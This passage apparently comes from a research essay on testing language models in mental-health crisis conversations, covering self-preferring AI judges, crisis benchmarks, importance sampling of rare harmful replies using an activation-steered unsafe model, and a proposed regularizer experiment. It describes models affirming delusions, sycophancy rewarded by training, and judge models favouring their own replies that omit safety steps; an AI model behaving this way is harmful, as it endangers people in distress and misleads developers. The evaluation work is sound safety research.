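AI judges may also miss these omissions. Rein and colleagues showed models their own reply alongside one that met a criterion theirs had failed, without revealing the criterion. The models usually chose their own. Of the weight the models had lost on failed criteria, 85% came from cases where they could identify the reply that met the criterion once told what it was, but had not chosen it as the better message. A developer who used such a model to label preferences could reward the omission. The models often gave reasons for leaving the step out, and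 the experiment cannot show whether their judgement or the clinicians' was better.

Longer replies tended to score higher on *DistressBench*, and a simple adjustment for length moved the top model to seventh. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since a reply needs more words to name a crisis line or set out a safety plan.

*K-Bench* used longer conversations, with up to 20 turns, and tested 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 simulated patients. Almost every configuration did well on clinical judgement, with an average of 99.8 out of 100. Scores for exploring the risk, such as by following up an ambiguous remark, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. This is further evidence that the remaining weaknesses concern risks that a user has not fully disclosed.

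Vowels and colleagues checked that their simulated patients resembled real users, but only for patients who were not at risk, because their source of real conversations excluded people at risk. The check provides no direct evidence that a simulated suicidal user writes like a real one. The same doubt applies to any evaluation without access to real crisis conversations.

In September 2026, OpenAI released *MentalHealthBench*, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, because OpenAI thought earlier benchmarks had concentrated on emergencies. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, reports that it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria. The broader range makes the benchmark more representative, but it also means that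 a single overall score could hide poor replies in emergencies, as an average over training conversations does. A developer would need to examine the emergency conversations separately.

These results do not show which training method made newer models better, and even a perfect evaluation of the finished models could not. Between GPT-4o and the models of 2026, developers changed the underlying models, the training data, the reward signals and the instructions that models receive before each conversation. Newer models may reinforce delusions less because clinicians wrote better examples, because the reward stopped favouring agreement, or because the regularizer changed.

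### Estimating rare harmful replies

A test usually samples only one or a few replies to each prompt, so it can miss a harmful reply that a model gives once in 10,000 times. Even 500 samples have only about a 5% chance of including such a reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each.

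Sampling that many replies is expensive, so they use importance sampling. They first create an unsafe version of the model, μ, by adding a vector to its internal activity that makes harmful replies more likely. They sample replies from μ and correct for the difference between the two models:

harmful rate ≈ average of h(y) · π(y|x) / μ(y|x), over replies y sampled from μ

Here h(y) is 1 if a judge considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose μ replies harmfully half the time, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely under μ as under the model being tested. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/5,000, and the average is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

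The correction works best when μ resembles the original model in everything except how often it does harm. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the steering strength that gives the most reliable estimate. They can also mix the two models' probabilities, or use the unsafe version only for the first few tokens. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it also worked for sycophancy.

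For crisis conversations, this could reveal a change that the KL curve does not show, such as the earlier example in which the rate of harmful replies rises from one in a million to one in 2,000. At the new rate, an ordinary test of 500 replies would have a 78% chance of finding no harmful ones. Importance sampling could estimate the rate from a few hundred replies if the unsafe version produces the same kind of harm as the tested model. If the unsafe version produced only crude encouragement of suicide while the tested model's failures were gentle affirmations of hopelessness, a small sample would probably underestimate the rate.

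Importance sampling cannot find the rare conversations. A model's overall rate of harm is Σ_x ρ(x) · (harmful rate for x), where ρ(x) is how often prompt x occurs. Importance sampling estimates only the harmful rate, and only for prompts the evaluator already has. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift this rate by several orders of magnitude, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal. They also use the estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on unseen prompts, but there is little reason to trust those predictions for indirect disclosures of suicidal thoughts if the original set contains none.

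### A test that would isolate the regularizer

To find out whether an average-case regularizer under-protects people in crisis, a researcher would have to compare training runs that differ only in the regularizer. All runs would start from the same model and use the same reward model, training prompts and number of updates. The researcher could then train with:

- no penalty
- the usual KL penalty, at several values of β
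- a KL penalty with a larger β in crisis conversations
- a limit on average harm over all conversations
- a separate limit on harm in crisis conversations

The run without a penalty is a necessary control. If failures in crisis conversations were no more common in that run than in the run with the average penalty, the average penalty was not protecting people in crisis. The penalized runs are most fairly compared at the same overall KL. If a larger β in crisis conversations reduced failures there, the improvement would then come from where the penalty applied, not simply from less tuning.

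For each run, the researcher would report KL and failure rates separately for ordinary and crisis conversations that were not in the training data. The crisis set should include indirect disclosures and long conversations, and abrupt refusals should count as failures along with harmful advice. The researcher should also run the same test on the reference model, and judges should not know which run produced a reply.

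A second set of runs would vary both the share of crisis conversations, for example from 5% to 0.05%, and the kind of reward. The earlier mathematics leads to different predictions for the two kinds.

| Reward in crisis conversations | Effect of making crises rarer, at the same β | Effect of a separate harm limit for crises |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the replies correctly | More drift and failures, if habits spread from ordinary conversations | Prevents much of the increase |
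| Favours affirming a delusion | Little change, if training runs long enough | Fewer failures at any share, if the cost model detects them |

Changing the share of crisis conversations also changes how many the model is trained on. To separate the two effects, the researcher could compare 500 crisis conversations among 10,000 prompts with 500 among a million. The second run would be much longer, so the researcher should also record results during training.

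About 430 crisis conversations per run would be enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%. If the log-ratios of individual replies had a standard deviation of 3 nats, as assumed earlier, the average KL in crisis conversations would have a standard error of about 0.14 nats. The estimate would be precise enough to detect a reversal, which requires a KL of at least 3.8 nats, but not a rise in harmful replies from 1% to 5%, which may require only 0.04 nats. Each setting would also need several runs with different random seeds, since Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β can end at quite different KL values.

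Simulated users would be enough for a first experiment, so no one in distress would have to talk to a model that researchers had deliberately trained on a faulty reward. Academic researchers could run it on a small open-weight model. For ChatGPT or Claude, only the developers have the reward models and training prompts that the comparison requires.
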